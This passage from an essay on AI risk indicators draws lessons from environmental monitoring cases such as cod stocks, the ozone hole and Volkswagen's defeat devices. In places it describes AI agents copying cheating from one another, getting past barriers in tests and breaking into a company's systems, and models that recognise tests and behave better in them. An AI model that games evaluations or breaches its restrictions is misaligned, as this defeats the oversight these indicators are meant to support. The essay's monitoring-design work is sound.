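The team's reply, *Balancing data treatments with geographic and taxonomic representation* (McRae, Marconi and colleagues, first posted in 2025), argues that the critics replaced one bias with another. The team calculates that the critics' recommended changes would remove 79% of the land populations from Central and South America, but only 18% of those from Europe and northern Asia. The index would then mostly describe well-monitored places, where declines have often been milder. The team also says that the critics switched off a limit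 on how much a population can change in one year, which made the effect of the other changes look larger.

McRae and colleagues also recalculated the index starting in 1970, 1980, 1990 and 2000, and found an average decline of 2.5% to 2.8% a year each time. This is good evidence that a few poor records from the 1970s do not explain the trend. It is weaker evidence against the other objections, because zeros and sampling errors could distort every decade in the same way.

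In their reply to the index team, Storch, Smyčka and Toszogyova point out that including sparse data, giving more weight to poorly covered regions and treating zeros as steep declines all push the index downwards. They accept that each choice has a justification, and admit they cannot tell whether the real decline is smaller than the published one. The index team agrees that nobody has a true figure to compare the index with.

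More calculations with the same data are therefore unlikely to settle the dispute. An agency that built an AI index would face similar choices, for example about how to treat countries with few incident reports. It should list the reasonable options before it sees the results, calculate the index with each and publish the whole range. It should also recalculate earlier years whenever the data change. The published decline in the Living Planet Index went from 69% in 2022 to 73% in 2024, but Ritchie explains that new data and the exclusion of non-native species had shifted the estimates for the whole period, so the four-point difference did not reflect a sudden further loss of wildlife.

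### One risk score or a dashboard

The Living Planet Index also shows why an agency might want a single number despite these problems. *Past, present, and future of the Living Planet Index* (Ledger, Loh and colleagues, 2023) reports that in the month after the 2020 edition came out, the report received over 290 million views on social media and 3,560 mentions in the news outlets that WWF monitored. About half of the English-language posts and articles in one analysis quoted the index. It has also been mentioned in the UK parliament and in a speech to heads of state at the United Nations. A table of 30 indicators would be very unlikely to get this much attention. However, Ledger and colleagues, who include members of the index team, also report headlines about populations being "wiped out", which the figure does not support.

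A single AI risk score might attract attention and give ministers a trend they could remember, but it could also hide the change that mattered most. Suppose an agency rates five risks from 0 (low) to 10 (high) and averages the ratings. In the first year, AI help with biological weapons gets a 2 and the other four risks each get a 5. In the second year, the biological risk rises to 10 and the others fall to 3, so the average stays at 4.4.

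| Way of combining the ratings | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Geometric mean | 4.2 | 3.8 |
| Highest rating | 5 | 10 |

The ordinary average stays the same and the geometric mean improves by 8%, although one risk has reached the top of the scale. The geometric mean responds most strongly to low values, so it plays down a single surge in risk, whereas it magnified a single collapse in wildlife. *Global monitoring for biodiversity* warns that a few extremes can hide a general improvement in wildlife or create a false one, and removes them before looking at general trends. An agency that did the same with AI risks might remove the danger it was supposed to watch for.

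Publishing only the highest of the five ratings would avoid this, but it would conceal any progress on the other four risks, and one faulty measurement could set off a false alarm. Changing the weights would not solve the problem either, because somebody would have to decide how many lost jobs are as bad as a small chance of a pandemic, and people who disagreed would have good reason to reject the score.

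The OECD's rules for indices would also forbid a single score for the whole DPSIR chain. The components of an index should come from the same step in the chain and should not cause one another, so an agency may not combine pressure and state indicators. If models became better at finding flaws and hospitals became faster at repairing them, the two changes could cancel out in the score, and readers would miss both the greater danger and the defences containing it. According to the Commission's manual, composite indicators are usually better for describing the broad context than for tracking a particular policy.

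A dashboard, which shows several indicators side by side in their own units, avoids most of these problems. Readers can see which risk has grown and what might reduce it, and they can apply their own weights. But companies and campaigners can quote only the figures that suit them, and newspapers may ignore the dashboard altogether. Even WWF's *Living Planet Report 2026* (2026) combines the two approaches. It leads with the 73% and acknowledges that a global average hides local details, then adds measures of extinction risk, the share of original biodiversity that remains, and documented extinctions.

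For AI, the dashboard is the better choice, because the worst risks are very different from one another and a single extreme value may matter more than the average. An agency could still use small indices within one category, such as the average time to patch in hospitals, banks and power companies, as long as it also printed the separate figures. It doesn't need a composite index to get public attention, since a single indicator can serve as the headline. METR's time horizon is an obvious candidate. The agency should print the highest risk rating and the name of that risk next to it, so that the headline figure doesn't draw attention away from a danger it doesn't measure.

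## Leading and lagging indicators

A lagging indicator changes only when the outcome of interest occurs, or afterwards, so it is little help in preventing that outcome. An agency would therefore want some leading indicators, which change before the outcome and early enough for someone to act.

An indicator leads or lags only relative to a stated outcome. If criminals use AI agents to shut down one hospital's network, the number of cancelled operations is a lagging indicator of harm to that hospital's patients, but it may also be a leading indicator of an attack on fifty hospitals at once. An indicator's place in the DPSIR chain therefore doesn't determine whether it leads or lags. Impacts come late in the chain, but a small impact can precede a much larger one. Demand for companion chatbots is a driver, the first stage of the chain, but it might fall only after newspapers reported that a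 chatbot had harmed a child.

Whether a warning comes early enough also depends on the decision it informs. Suppose the share of hospitals with outdated software rises nine months before successful attacks do, and the agency takes six months to collect and publish the figure. Hospitals then have three months' warning, which is enough to check their backups but probably not to replace their software.

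### The Texas City refinery explosion

Oil refineries rarely explode, so their managers need evidence other than past explosions to judge the risk of one. On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a tower while starting up a unit. According to the *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2022) from the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), safety valves then opened and released hot, flammable liquid into a drum whose chimney was open to the air. The drum overflowed, the liquid caught fire, and the explosions killed 15 people and injured 180.

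The refinery had been doing well by the measure BP watched most closely, its injury rate. That rate was a third of the industry average, according to *Thinking about process safety indicators* (Hopkins, 2009). Three people died at the refinery in 2004, but the official rate left out deaths, and it improved so much that year that BP made an extra payment to the whole workforce.

The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) found that BP had mistaken declining injury rates for evidence that it was controlling the risk of a major accident. Most refinery injuries come from falls, vehicles and similar hazards, while explosions come from leaks, worn pipes and failed alarms, and are too rare to affect the injury rate in a normal year. After three incidents at its plant in Grangemouth, Scotland, in 2000, BP had already acknowledged that injury figures could give "a false sense of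 security".

BP also had more relevant data. The number of leaks of oil, gas or other substances from equipment at Texas City rose from 399 in 2002 to 493 in 2003 and 607 in 2004. But BP did not include these leaks in managers' performance contracts, and it merged the figures from different refineries when reporting them to senior executives.

The Baker panel criticised BP for relying on lagging indicators. Hopkins thinks this criticism is misplaced, because the main problem with BP's injury rate was that it measured the wrong hazard. The panel recommended a combined count of fires, explosions, leaks and related injuries, which is also a lagging indicator by the panel's definition.

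The refinery's own figures support Hopkins. The panel classed overdue equipment inspections as a leading indicator. At Texas City these fell from 2,105 in 2002 to 1,788 in 2004, while leaks rose by 52%. A manager who looked only at the trend in overdue inspections would have seen an improvement. An AI developer could make a similar mistake by taking a fall in offensive chatbot answers as evidence that its agents were less likely to break out of their restrictions.

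The oil industry was slow to learn this. An investigator quoted by the safety magazine SHP saw an "eerie resemblance" between Texas City and the 2010 explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. Both accidents coincided with events celebrating workers' injury records.

### Four tiers of events

After the Texas City refinery explosion, the Chemical Safety Board asked the American Petroleum Institute (API), a trade association, and the United Steelworkers union to develop standard indicators together. The union withdrew in 2009 because management had too many of the votes. API published the standard, Recommended Practice 754, in 2010. The table summarizes the standard's four tiers, based on slides by API (2024), and adds possible AI equivalents for illustration.

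| Tier | At a refinery | AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Release that causes a death, an injury with days off work, or fire damage above $100,000 | AI agent causes a death or shuts down a hospital |
| 2 | Release with smaller consequences, such as fire damage above $2,500 | AI agent causes minor loss or damage |
| 3 | Equipment exceeds its safe limits, or a safety system has to step in | Agent gets past one barrier and another stops it |
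| 4 | Share of training, inspections and emergency drills completed | Share of planned barrier tests completed |

API calls the top two tiers lagging and the other two leading. It collects only Tier 1 and 2 events from companies, and converts them into a rate so that large and small sites can be compared:

rate = events × 200,000 / hours worked

The rate is the number of events per 200,000 hours worked, roughly what a hundred full-time employees work in a year. At a refinery where people work 4 million hours a year, one event gives a rate of 0.05 and two give 0.10. If such a refinery averaged one event a year, chance alone would produce none in about 37% of years and two or more in about 26%. Its managers could mistake this random variation for a change in safety.

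The first criticism in CSB's *Recommendations Status Change Summary*, an earlier evaluation of the standard, is that Tier 1 and 2 events are probably too rare to be useful at a single site, or even for most companies. Tier 3 and 4 events are more common, but each company defines its own, so outsiders can't compare them. The Board closed its recommendation in 2022, after a third edition, although the drafting committee still lacked the regulators, community leaders and environmental groups the Board had wanted. An AI agency would face the same choice between rare events that all developers count the same way and more common events that each developer counts differently.

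### Whether the labels matter

Hopkins also examined a British government guide to safety indicators and found that it used "leading" and "lagging" inconsistently. If a safety alarm fails a routine test, the failure is leading under the guide's formal definition because staff found it during a planned check, but lagging under the guide's distinction between inputs and outcomes because the alarm had already stopped working. *Why a near miss is never a leading indicator* takes the second view of near misses, arguing that each is the unwanted outcome of a failed barrier and is informative for that reason.

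Naming the outcome removes the contradiction. The failed alarm lags the breakdown of the alarm and leads a possible explosion.

Hopkins concludes that it hardly matters whether an indicator is labelled leading or lagging. It should show how well the safety controls work, and the events it counts should be common enough to give a meaningful rate. He recommends counting failures in real operation where possible, and relying on tests and inspections only as far as necessary to find enough events. The right choice depends on scale, since a whole industry may have enough deaths for a meaningful rate while a single plant has none for years.

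For AI, a regulator might count, across the industry, the barriers that failed while agents were doing real work. A single developer with only one such failure every few years would count failures in tests instead. If it had too few of those, it could track whether it ran its tests at all, but this would be the weakest measure. Hopkins points out that companies can improve activity figures by lowering quality, such as by training more people with a shorter course.

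His advice suits a manager who wants to know how well the controls work today. But a government that needs a year to prepare hospitals for an attack still needs the distinction, because it has to know which figures change a year beforehand.

### Early-warning signals in ecology

Some ecologists look for warnings in a system's ordinary fluctuations. A lake that slowly receives more nutrients may stay clear for years and then suddenly turn murky. Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues (2009), in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, explain that such a lake might give a warning even if its average condition barely changes, because it recovers more slowly from small disturbances such as storms as it approaches the tipping point.

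Slower recovery has two symptoms. Each disturbance lasts longer, so one week's measurement resembles the previous week's more closely, which statisticians call higher autocorrelation. New disturbances also arrive before old ones have faded, so the measurements vary more. In a simple model, *a* is the share of a disturbance that remains at the next measurement, and *s* is the typical size of a new shock:

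next deviation = a × present deviation + new shock

variance = s² / (1 − a²)

If half of each shock remains after a week, the variance is 1.33 s². If 90% remains, it is 5.26 s², about four times as much, even though the shocks are no larger. The autocorrelation, which equals *a*, rises from 0.5 to 0.9.

The method has worked in a whole-lake experiment. *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011) describes how researchers added top predators to a lake over three years to destabilise its food web, and left a neighbouring lake alone for comparison. Warning signals appeared more than a year before the change was complete, but the researchers knew which lake they were pushing towards a sudden change.

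In other systems the signals can be absent or misleading. *Early warning signals* (Boettiger, Ross and Hastings, 2013) collects examples of sudden shifts without slower recovery, and of slower recovery without a sudden shift. In one model, the numbers of a prey species vary less, not more, as predators push it towards extinction. *Ruelle–Pollicott Theory for Metastable Systems* (2026) explains that a large random shock can tip a system that is still stable. Where many variables interact, the signals may appear only very close to the tipping point, according to *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026). *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis* (Jäger and Füllsack, 2019) identifies classes of systems that always show the signals and never tip.

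Tests of early warning signals on ordinary monitoring data have been discouraging. *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* (O'Brien, Deb and colleagues, 2023) examined plankton records from nine lakes, including many that showed no critical transition. Most indicators predicted the outcome no better than chance. One version of a machine-learning model detected 92% of the transitions in monthly data but correctly classified only 20% of the cases without a transition.

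Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026), in *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, compared five honeybee colonies that collapsed from mite infestation with five treated colonies that survived. They scored each indicator on how well it separated the two groups, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. With daily temperatures, variance scored 0.32 and autocorrelation 0.48. The highest score, 0.66, came from the fall in average temperature in more frequent readings. Ten hives are too few for precise scores, but the signals also performed poorly in computer simulations, where they needed about 1,600 days of data to become statistically significant and none did so reliably within a year.

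### Whether AI data could contain such signals

Proverbio and colleagues separate three questions that also apply to AI: whether the system can tip in a way that produces warning signals, whether those signals can be detected in the available data, and whether they can be used to tell systems that later collapse from those that don't.

The theory does not apply to capability figures, because it concerns systems that return to equilibrium after a disturbance, while the time horizons of AI models have kept growing. Any steadily growing series has high autocorrelation, so measuring it would be uninformative here.

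Recovery time after failures is a better candidate for a leading indicator. If a hospital took two hours to resume normal work after an outage of its AI services one year and five hours the next, its staff might be losing the ability to manage without them. This loss could reinforce itself, since less skilled staff rely on the AI more. But a hospital might have only a few outages a year, and nobody has records comparing recovery times at hospitals that later failed badly with those at hospitals that coped. Recovery time would still be worth publishing simply as a measure of dependence.

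Teams of AI agents produce much denser data. Vaid's experiments showed that agents copy cheating from one another. Suppose each cheating agent leads an average of *R* others to cheat. As long as *R* is below 1, one original case leads to this many in all:

total cases = 1 / (1 − R)

The total is 2 if *R* is 0.5 and 10 if *R* is 0.9. If *R* is 1 or above, cheating could spread until there were no more agents to affect. Outbreaks that grow larger and take longer to die out would therefore be a warning, and a developer could look for them in its logs. However, the theory assumes that conditions change slowly. A company that replaces the model in all its agents overnight could push *R* from 0.5 to 1.2 without any long outbreaks in between.

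### How quickly AI data go stale

A leading indicator loses its value if the data are too old. When a quantity grows at a steady rate, an old figure understates the present one by this factor:

factor = 2^(age of data / doubling time)

The table applies the formula to time horizons, with METR's recent doubling time of 3.6 months and its longer-term estimate of about 6.4 months.

| Age of data | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 6.4 months |
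|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| 12 months | 10 | 3.7 |
| 18 months | 32 | 7.0 |

At the recent pace, a report would understate the time horizon tenfold if its test results were a year old, and 32-fold if they were 18 months old. Results can easily get this old if evaluators take months to publish them and an agency then takes months to review them.

A tenfold increase in the time horizon does not mean a tenfold increase in risk. On the simplest version of METR's success curve, if an attack would take a skilled person 20 hours, a model with a 2-hour horizon succeeds in 9% of attempts, one with a 20-hour horizon in 50%, and one with a 200-hour horizon in 91%. The first tenfold increase multiplies the chance of success by 5.5, and the second by only 1.8.

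Risk can also grow faster than the horizon. If an attacker had to complete five such tasks in a row without retrying, the first tenfold increase in the horizon would raise the chance of success about 5,000-fold, from 0.0006% to 3%. The harm also depends on how many people try and how well the hospitals defend themselves. An agency therefore cannot update last year's risk estimate by multiplying it by the growth in the horizon.

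Other indicators go out of date more slowly. If hospitals cut the time they take to install software fixes by 10% a year, a figure from 18 months ago is only about 17% too high. Printing the measurement date beside each indicator would show readers which figures they can still rely on.

### False alarms and missed warnings

Even a good indicator of a rare event gives mostly false alarms. Suppose a certain kind of disaster has a 5% chance of happening in any year. An indicator gives an alarm before 80% of the disasters, and also in 10% of the years without one. Over 1,000 such years, the results would on average be:

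| | Disaster | No disaster | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| No alarm | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 alarms, or about 30%, are true. The indicator is still informative, because an alarm raises the probability of disaster from 5% to 30% and the absence of an alarm lowers it to about 1%. If the disaster were ten times rarer, only about 4% of alarms would be true.

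An alarm from the machine-learning model that O'Brien and colleagues tested on lakes would be almost worthless here. Given the model's rates of detection and false alarms, an alarm would raise the estimated probability of disaster from 5% to less than 6%.

On average, responding to a 30% alarm pays for itself if the loss prevented would be more than about 3.4 times the cost of the response. For example, spending $100 million on emergency repairs would make sense if they would prevent a loss of $400 million, but not one of $200 million.

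The agency could also wait for a second indicator of the same quality to confirm the alarm. If their errors were independent, 77% of confirmed alarms would be true, but the pair would catch only 64% of disasters instead of 80%. The errors of two AI tests may not be independent, since a model that detects that one is a test may also detect the other. It may be better to take easy precautions after the first alarm, such as checking backups, and save more demanding ones for a confirmed alarm.

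The UN's scientific panel on AI describes an evidence dilemma, the choice between acting on weak evidence and waiting too long. Environmental history contains many examples of waiting too long, some of which the European Environment Agency collected in *Late lessons from early warnings* (two volumes, 2001 and 2013). A British factory inspector, Lucy Deane, warned of the dangers of asbestos dust in 1898, but the United Kingdom did not ban the last type of asbestos until 1999.

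Such cases show how much harm delay can do, but not how often warnings are right, because the Agency chose them for their lessons about delay. In the 2013 volume, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner therefore examined 88 cases that critics had described as false alarms, and judged that only four were. Most of the others involved risks that proved real, questions that scientists had not settled, or alarms on which no regulator had acted.

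The review found only four real false alarms among its 88 cases, which is better evidence that critics call warnings false too readily than of how often warnings in general are false. Somebody had chosen to criticise each of the 88, and many forgotten warnings never made the list. One of the four also shows that overreaction can do harm. In 1976 the United States vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu epidemic that never came, and some developed a paralysing nerve disorder.

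### Testing an indicator for something that has never happened

The false-alarm calculation assumed that the indicator's accuracy was known. For a disaster that has never happened, an agency can estimate how often the indicator gives false alarms in quiet years, but it has no cases from which to estimate how many disasters the indicator would catch, so it can test the indicator only indirectly.

An agency can use near misses in place of disasters to test leading indicators. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026, for example, an agency could have checked whether agents had been breaking more rules in tests during the preceding months. One event would prove little, but a dozen might reveal a pattern. This method works only if near misses and disasters have the same causes. Hopkins cites the safety researcher Andrew Hale's argument that many people wrongly treat minor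 accidents as precursors of major ones. Sprained ankles at Texas City, unlike leaks, could not have led to an explosion.

Forecasts can be used to test an indicator before anything goes wrong. Forecasters could estimate the probability of intermediate outcomes, such as whether hired testers will break into more than a tenth of a sample of hospitals next year. A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the result, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If the event happens, a forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and a forecast of 50% scores 0.25, so lower is better. If forecasters who see the indicator score better over many questions than those who don't, the indicator contains useful information about those outcomes. It may still not help predict whether a break-in will lead to a national disaster.

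Back-testing applies the indicator to past data to see whether it would have warned of the events that followed. It is easy to do badly, because researchers who choose an indicator after seeing the events will find one that fits, and a test that includes only disasters can't reveal false alarms. The studies of lakes and beehives were more convincing because they included cases without a collapse. The agency should also use only the data that were available at the time. Today's count of AI incidents for 2025, for example, includes cases that editors added later.

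An indicator could pass all these tests and still miss a disaster that happened in a new way. Lenton (2011) distinguishes three kinds of warning about climate tipping points: that an event could occur, that it is becoming more likely, and when it will happen. For an unprecedented AI disaster, an agency can often support the first kind of warning and sometimes the second, but hardly ever the third. Hospitals therefore also need protection that works without a warning, such as backups and staff who can manage with paper records.

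## Environmental indicators that gave the wrong picture

Indicators can mislead even when the problem is familiar and the data are plentiful. Trawlers kept catching cod at a high rate while the stock collapsed, and software marked correct ozone readings as suspect. Volkswagen sold cars that met emissions limits only in laboratory tests, and Chinese officials overstated their country's fish catches. Each of these errors could also occur in AI monitoring, some more easily than in environmental monitoring.

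### Northern cod

The northern cod stock, off Newfoundland and Labrador, once supported one of the world's largest fisheries. Boats from 13 countries caught about 800,000 tonnes in 1968, but the stock shrank, and by 1978 the catch was down to 139,000 tonnes. In 1977 Canada extended its fishing zone to 200 nautical miles, which kept out most foreign trawlers, and the fish began to recover. *The Northern Cod Crisis* (Emery, 1992), a paper for the Canadian parliament, reports that the annual quota rose from 135,000 tonnes in 1978 to 266,000 in 1984.

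Government scientists estimated the size of the stock from surveys by research vessels and from the commercial catch rate, the amount of fish that boats catch for a given effort, such as an hour of trawling. The catch rate more than tripled between 1978 and 1985. In *Sudden Changes in the Perception of Stock Size and Reference Catch Levels*, Baird, Bishop and Murphy, who were among the scientists responsible, report that the surveys always gave lower estimates than the catch rate did. The scientists usually chose a figure midway between the two because they had no good reason to trust one source more than the other.

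Their 1987 assessment put the stock at about 1.5 million tonnes. By 1989 they had concluded that this was far too high, and a later assessment put the 1986 stock at about 60% of the earlier estimate. Under the government's own fishing policy, the new figures implied a quota of 125,000 tonnes for 1989. The government set it at 235,000, partly to protect jobs. By 1992 the fish old enough to spawn weighed an estimated 72,000 to 110,000 tonnes, compared with about 400,000 four years earlier, and the government stopped the fishery, which had supported some 31,000 jobs.

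Fisheries scientists often describe the relation between catch rates and fish like this, where *N* is the amount of fish and *q* is how easily the fleet catches them:

catch rate = q × N^b

If *b* is 1, the catch rate falls in proportion to the stock. If *b* is less than 1, it falls more slowly, which scientists call hyperstability. For example, if *b* is 0.7 and a stock has lost 75% of its fish, the catch rate is still 38% of its original level (0.25^0.7 ≈ 0.38). A manager who assumed that *b* was 1 would think 38% of the fish remained, and so overestimate the stock by half.

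Catch rates can stay high while a fish stock declines, a pattern called hyperstability, when the remaining fish gather in dense shoals and boats follow them. Harley, Myers and Dunn (2001), in *Is catch-per-unit-effort proportional to abundance?*, compared 297 series of catch rates with independent surveys. They estimated *b*, the exponent relating catch rate to abundance, which is below 1 under hyperstability. The average *b* for the three groups of fish was between 0.64 and 0.75, and their simulations suggested that even these values were about 10% too high. Cod showed the least hyperstability. *The illusion of plenty* describes how hyperstability hid collapses in two recreational fisheries where people fished spawning shoals, and recommends giving catch rates less weight where independent data exist.

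Catch rates can also mislead because catchability (*q*) changes. If better equipment and experience made a fleet 10% more effective each year, its catch rate would almost double in seven years even if the number of fish stayed the same. Baird and colleagues attributed the rise after 1978 partly to such improvements.

The role of catch rates in the cod collapse is still disputed. Hutchings and Myers (1994) named reliance on them as one of the two main reasons for the overfishing, and estimated *b* at 0.4 to 0.5. Murphy and Shelton (1997) reply in *Commercial Catch Rate Data as an Index of Cod Abundance* that the relation between catch rate and abundance was close to a straight line until 1984. Murphy had also helped to write the earlier account that blamed improvements in the fleet. Murphy and Shelton argue that the 1986 research survey was by far the biggest cause of the inflated 1987 assessment.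 The survey wrongly indicated a sudden jump in the number of fish, while the catch rate hardly changed. The scientists had found the jump plausible because unusually cold water might have made the two previous surveys too low.

Even so, Murphy and Shelton accept that catch rates rose from 1988 to 1990 while the stock was declining, either because the boats had become more effective or because the cod had crowded into a small area. *Did over-reliance on commercial catch rate data precipitate the collapse* finds that catch rates inflated the estimates in some years, but it reports no evidence that the assumed value of *b* contributed significantly to the collapse. Hyperstability is therefore a poor explanation for the whole collapse, but it may help to explain the last years before the closure, when a reliable warning would have mattered most.

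Fishermen in small boats near the coast questioned the official view in the mid-1980s, as their catches fell from 113,000 tonnes in 1982 to 72,000 in 1986. But their catches recovered to about 113,000 tonnes in 1990, two years before the closure. An agency that had switched to using these catches as its indicator would have received an early warning and then false reassurance.

AI monitoring could repeat the error if an agency looked for something mainly where it was common. Suppose the agency wants to know how many of a country's 1,000 hospitals can still work without AI, and each year it tests ten that volunteer. Hospitals that expect to pass are more likely to volunteer. The number that can work without AI might fall from 800 to 200, and all ten volunteers could still pass. If the agency chose ten hospitals at random, it would expect about eight to pass before the fall and two after it.

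Canada reopened the commercial northern cod fishery in 2024, and the stock is now officially in the "Healthy Zone". Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026) puts the spawning stock at 542,000 tonnes. According to the same assessment, the official status has tended to improve more than the increase in fish would justify, because scientists have lowered the reference values that define the zones. The same could happen in AI if a developer raised the capability level at which it considers a model dangerous. An agency should therefore print the underlying measurement beside the label.

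### Ozone readings that looked like errors

In May 1985, scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that much of the ozone above their Halley station was disappearing each spring. NASA satellites had been measuring ozone over Antarctica for years. According to a popular story, NASA missed the discovery because its software had deleted the low readings as errors.

The statistician Friedrich Pukelsheim kept hearing that NASA's software had discarded low ozone readings over Antarctica. The colleagues who told him this could not support it, so he asked NASA. *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (Pukelsheim, 1990) printed the reply from Richard McPeters, the head of NASA's ozone processing team. The software had kept the readings but flagged those below 180 Dobson units as possible errors. That threshold corresponds to a layer of pure ozone 1.8 millimetres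 thick at standard temperature and pressure.

The flag had a technical purpose, which Bhartia and McPeters (2018) explain in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole*. The software calculated total ozone using 21 standard profiles of how ozone varies with altitude. These covered totals from 200 to 650 units, so the software could not reliably calculate values far outside that range. Scientists at the time expected global ozone to fall by only about 1% per decade, so they had little reason to prepare for such low values. The table shows how the discovery unfolded.

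| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 1983 | Ozone over Halley falls below 200 units. Jonathan Shanklin, one of the British scientists, asks NASA whether satellites confirm the low values, but writes to a centre that does not manage the satellite instruments. |
| Mid-1984 | NASA processes the October 1983 data, about nine months late, and notices a sudden increase in flagged readings. It compares them with measurements from the South Pole station, which look normal. |
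| October 1984 | New measurements from the South Pole agree with the satellite. |
| December 1984 | The NASA team submits a summary of its findings for a conference. |
| May 1985 | The British team publishes its results. |
| August 1985 | The NASA team presents a map of the ozone hole at the conference. |

Comparing the satellite's readings with those from the South Pole station caused much of the confusion. The station had reported about 300 units where the satellite measured less than 180, but its staff had used the wrong wavelengths. Halley's data would have supported the satellite, but the British did not send them to the international archive that NASA used.

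Most of this account comes from NASA scientists defending their own work, but other evidence supports it. Gavin Schmidt's *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?* (2017) provides a copy of the conference summary that the NASA team submitted five months before the British paper appeared. Joe Farman, who led the British team, criticised NASA harshly in a British Library interview that a reader quotes below Schmidt's article. He said that about 70% of the October data had carried flags and that nobody had looked at them, but he agreed that NASA had not deleted the data.

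NASA may also have had an earlier hint. In *Discovering the ozone hole*, Kleespies (2015) recalls that in 1978, as a young programmer, he plotted rejected satellite readings from 1970 and 1971. The implausibly low readings came mostly from Antarctica. Senior scientists discussed the plot for almost an hour but could not explain it. Kleespies sees the pattern as an early sign of ozone destruction, but Bhartia and McPeters write that nobody could then tell whether such values were real or measurement errors.

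People who test AI face a similar choice when a test environment breaks down. They have good reason to discard the run, because they may learn nothing about the model from its result. But an agent that gets past a barrier can leave a test in much the same condition as a technical fault would. Suppose evaluators complete 1,000 runs, discard 200 as faulty and find eight violations in the rest. They would report a violation rate of 1%. The true rate across all 1,000 runs could be anywhere from 0.8%, if no discarded run contained a violation, to 20.8%, if every one did.

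An agency should publish the share of discarded runs as a separate indicator and investigate any sudden rise. It should also check whether its measurement scale can record unexpected results. Satellite software that could not handle very low ozone values had a limit similar to that of a saturated benchmark, which cannot register further improvement.

### Diesel cars and Goodhart's law

Diesel carmakers had much more control over their results than the cod or the ozone layer did. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* describes software that Volkswagen, Audi and Porsche installed on certain diesel vehicles. The software turned the emissions controls fully on only when it detected a test. In normal driving, the vehicles emitted up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide as the standard allowed.

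Volkswagen's software could recognise the test because the official procedure was always the same. According to Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, the software used the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. Manufacturers' checks of cars in use and the EPA's laboratory tests had not revealed the problem. Researchers at West Virginia University found the first evidence when they tested a Volkswagen Jetta, a Passat and a BMW X5 on the road as well as in the laboratory.

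The nonprofit International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT) had commissioned those tests. The results raised questions, which the EPA and the California Air Resources Board (CARB) investigated. CARB's 2015 announcement, *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, reports that Volkswagen admitted using the software only after the two agencies demanded an explanation.

Volkswagen's software was an extreme case of a wider gap between diesel emissions in the laboratory and on the road. A study of 11 major markets, which the ICCT summarised in 2017, found that light diesel vehicles, including cars, emitted on average 2.3 times the limit for nitrogen oxides in real driving, and heavy ones 1.45 times. These averages do not show how much of the excess came from illegal software and how much from engines that performed better in tests without it. The largest violations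 did not necessarily do the most harm. In the United States, where excess diesel emissions caused an estimated 1,100 deaths in 2015, heavy vehicles had ten times the impact of diesel cars.

The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical relation tends to break down once authorities use it for control, which is now known as Goodhart's law. Laboratory tests of diesel cars were once a reasonable guide to emissions on the road, because a clean engine would do well in both settings. But a company that needed a good test result to sell its cars could profit from an engine that was clean only in the laboratory.

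Goodhart's law describes a tendency, and some measures remain useful after they become targets. Negotiators used critical loads to set national sulphur cuts, and the figures stayed useful because a country could improve them mainly by emitting less sulphur. A measure is more likely to fail as a target when the number is easier to improve than what it represents.

AI developers often test their own models, and they can influence the results without lying. They benefit from high scores for useful work and low scores for dangerous abilities. Suppose a model succeeds in 5% of attempts at a certain cyberattack. A developer that allows one attempt per target can truthfully report a 5% success rate. If the attempts are independent, an attacker who can try 50 times has a 92% chance (1 − 0.95^50) of succeeding at least once. The developer could also lower the score by giving the model fewer tools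 than an attacker would, or raise a score for useful work by training the model on tasks that closely resemble the test.

A model that recognises tests and behaves better in them would have the same effect as Volkswagen's software, even if nobody intended it. It would also be harder to investigate, because engineers can search a car's software for instructions that respond to the steering wheel, but a model's tendencies come from the combined effect of billions of numbers. AI is easier to check than a car in one respect, because testers can run an open-weight model thousands of times under slightly different conditions to find out what changes its behaviour.

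### False and selective reports

A government or company can also report false numbers, or measure only when the result will look good. The United Nations Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) compiles world fish catch statistics largely from figures that national governments send it. Those figures showed the world catch growing by about 330,000 tonnes a year after 1988. In *Systematic distortions in world fisheries catch trends*, Watson and Pauly (2001) concluded that the catch had been falling by about 360,000 tonnes a year, and that exaggerated figures from China had hidden the decline.

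Watson and Pauly used a statistical model to predict catches in each part of the ocean from conditions such as depth and the growth of plankton. For 1999, the model predicted a Chinese catch of about 5.5 million tonnes, but China had reported about 10.1 million. This gap is good evidence that the Chinese figures were much too high, but the model's prediction is weaker evidence of the exact catch, since Chinese waters may differ from others in ways the model did not include. Local officials had an incentive to exaggerate because their promotion depended partly on increasing production.

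One large contributor can reverse an AI trend in the same way. Suppose five developers report how many serious violations their agents commit. Four each report an increase from 100 to 120. The fifth, which has the most users, reports a fall from 600 to 400 when its violations actually rose to 720. The published total then drops from 1,000 to 880, although the true number has risen to 1,200. An agency could publish the total both with and without its largest contributor, so that readers could see when a trend depends on a single company.

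In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022) studied air quality in China before and after the government automated its monitors. Reported concentrations of PM10 (particles up to ten micrometres across) rose by 35% immediately after automation and stayed higher. If the new figures were correct, the old ones had been about 26% too low. Cities automated on different dates, so a change in the weather is unlikely to explain the jump. But the jump alone doesn't show whether the earlier figures were falsified or the new equipment measured differently.

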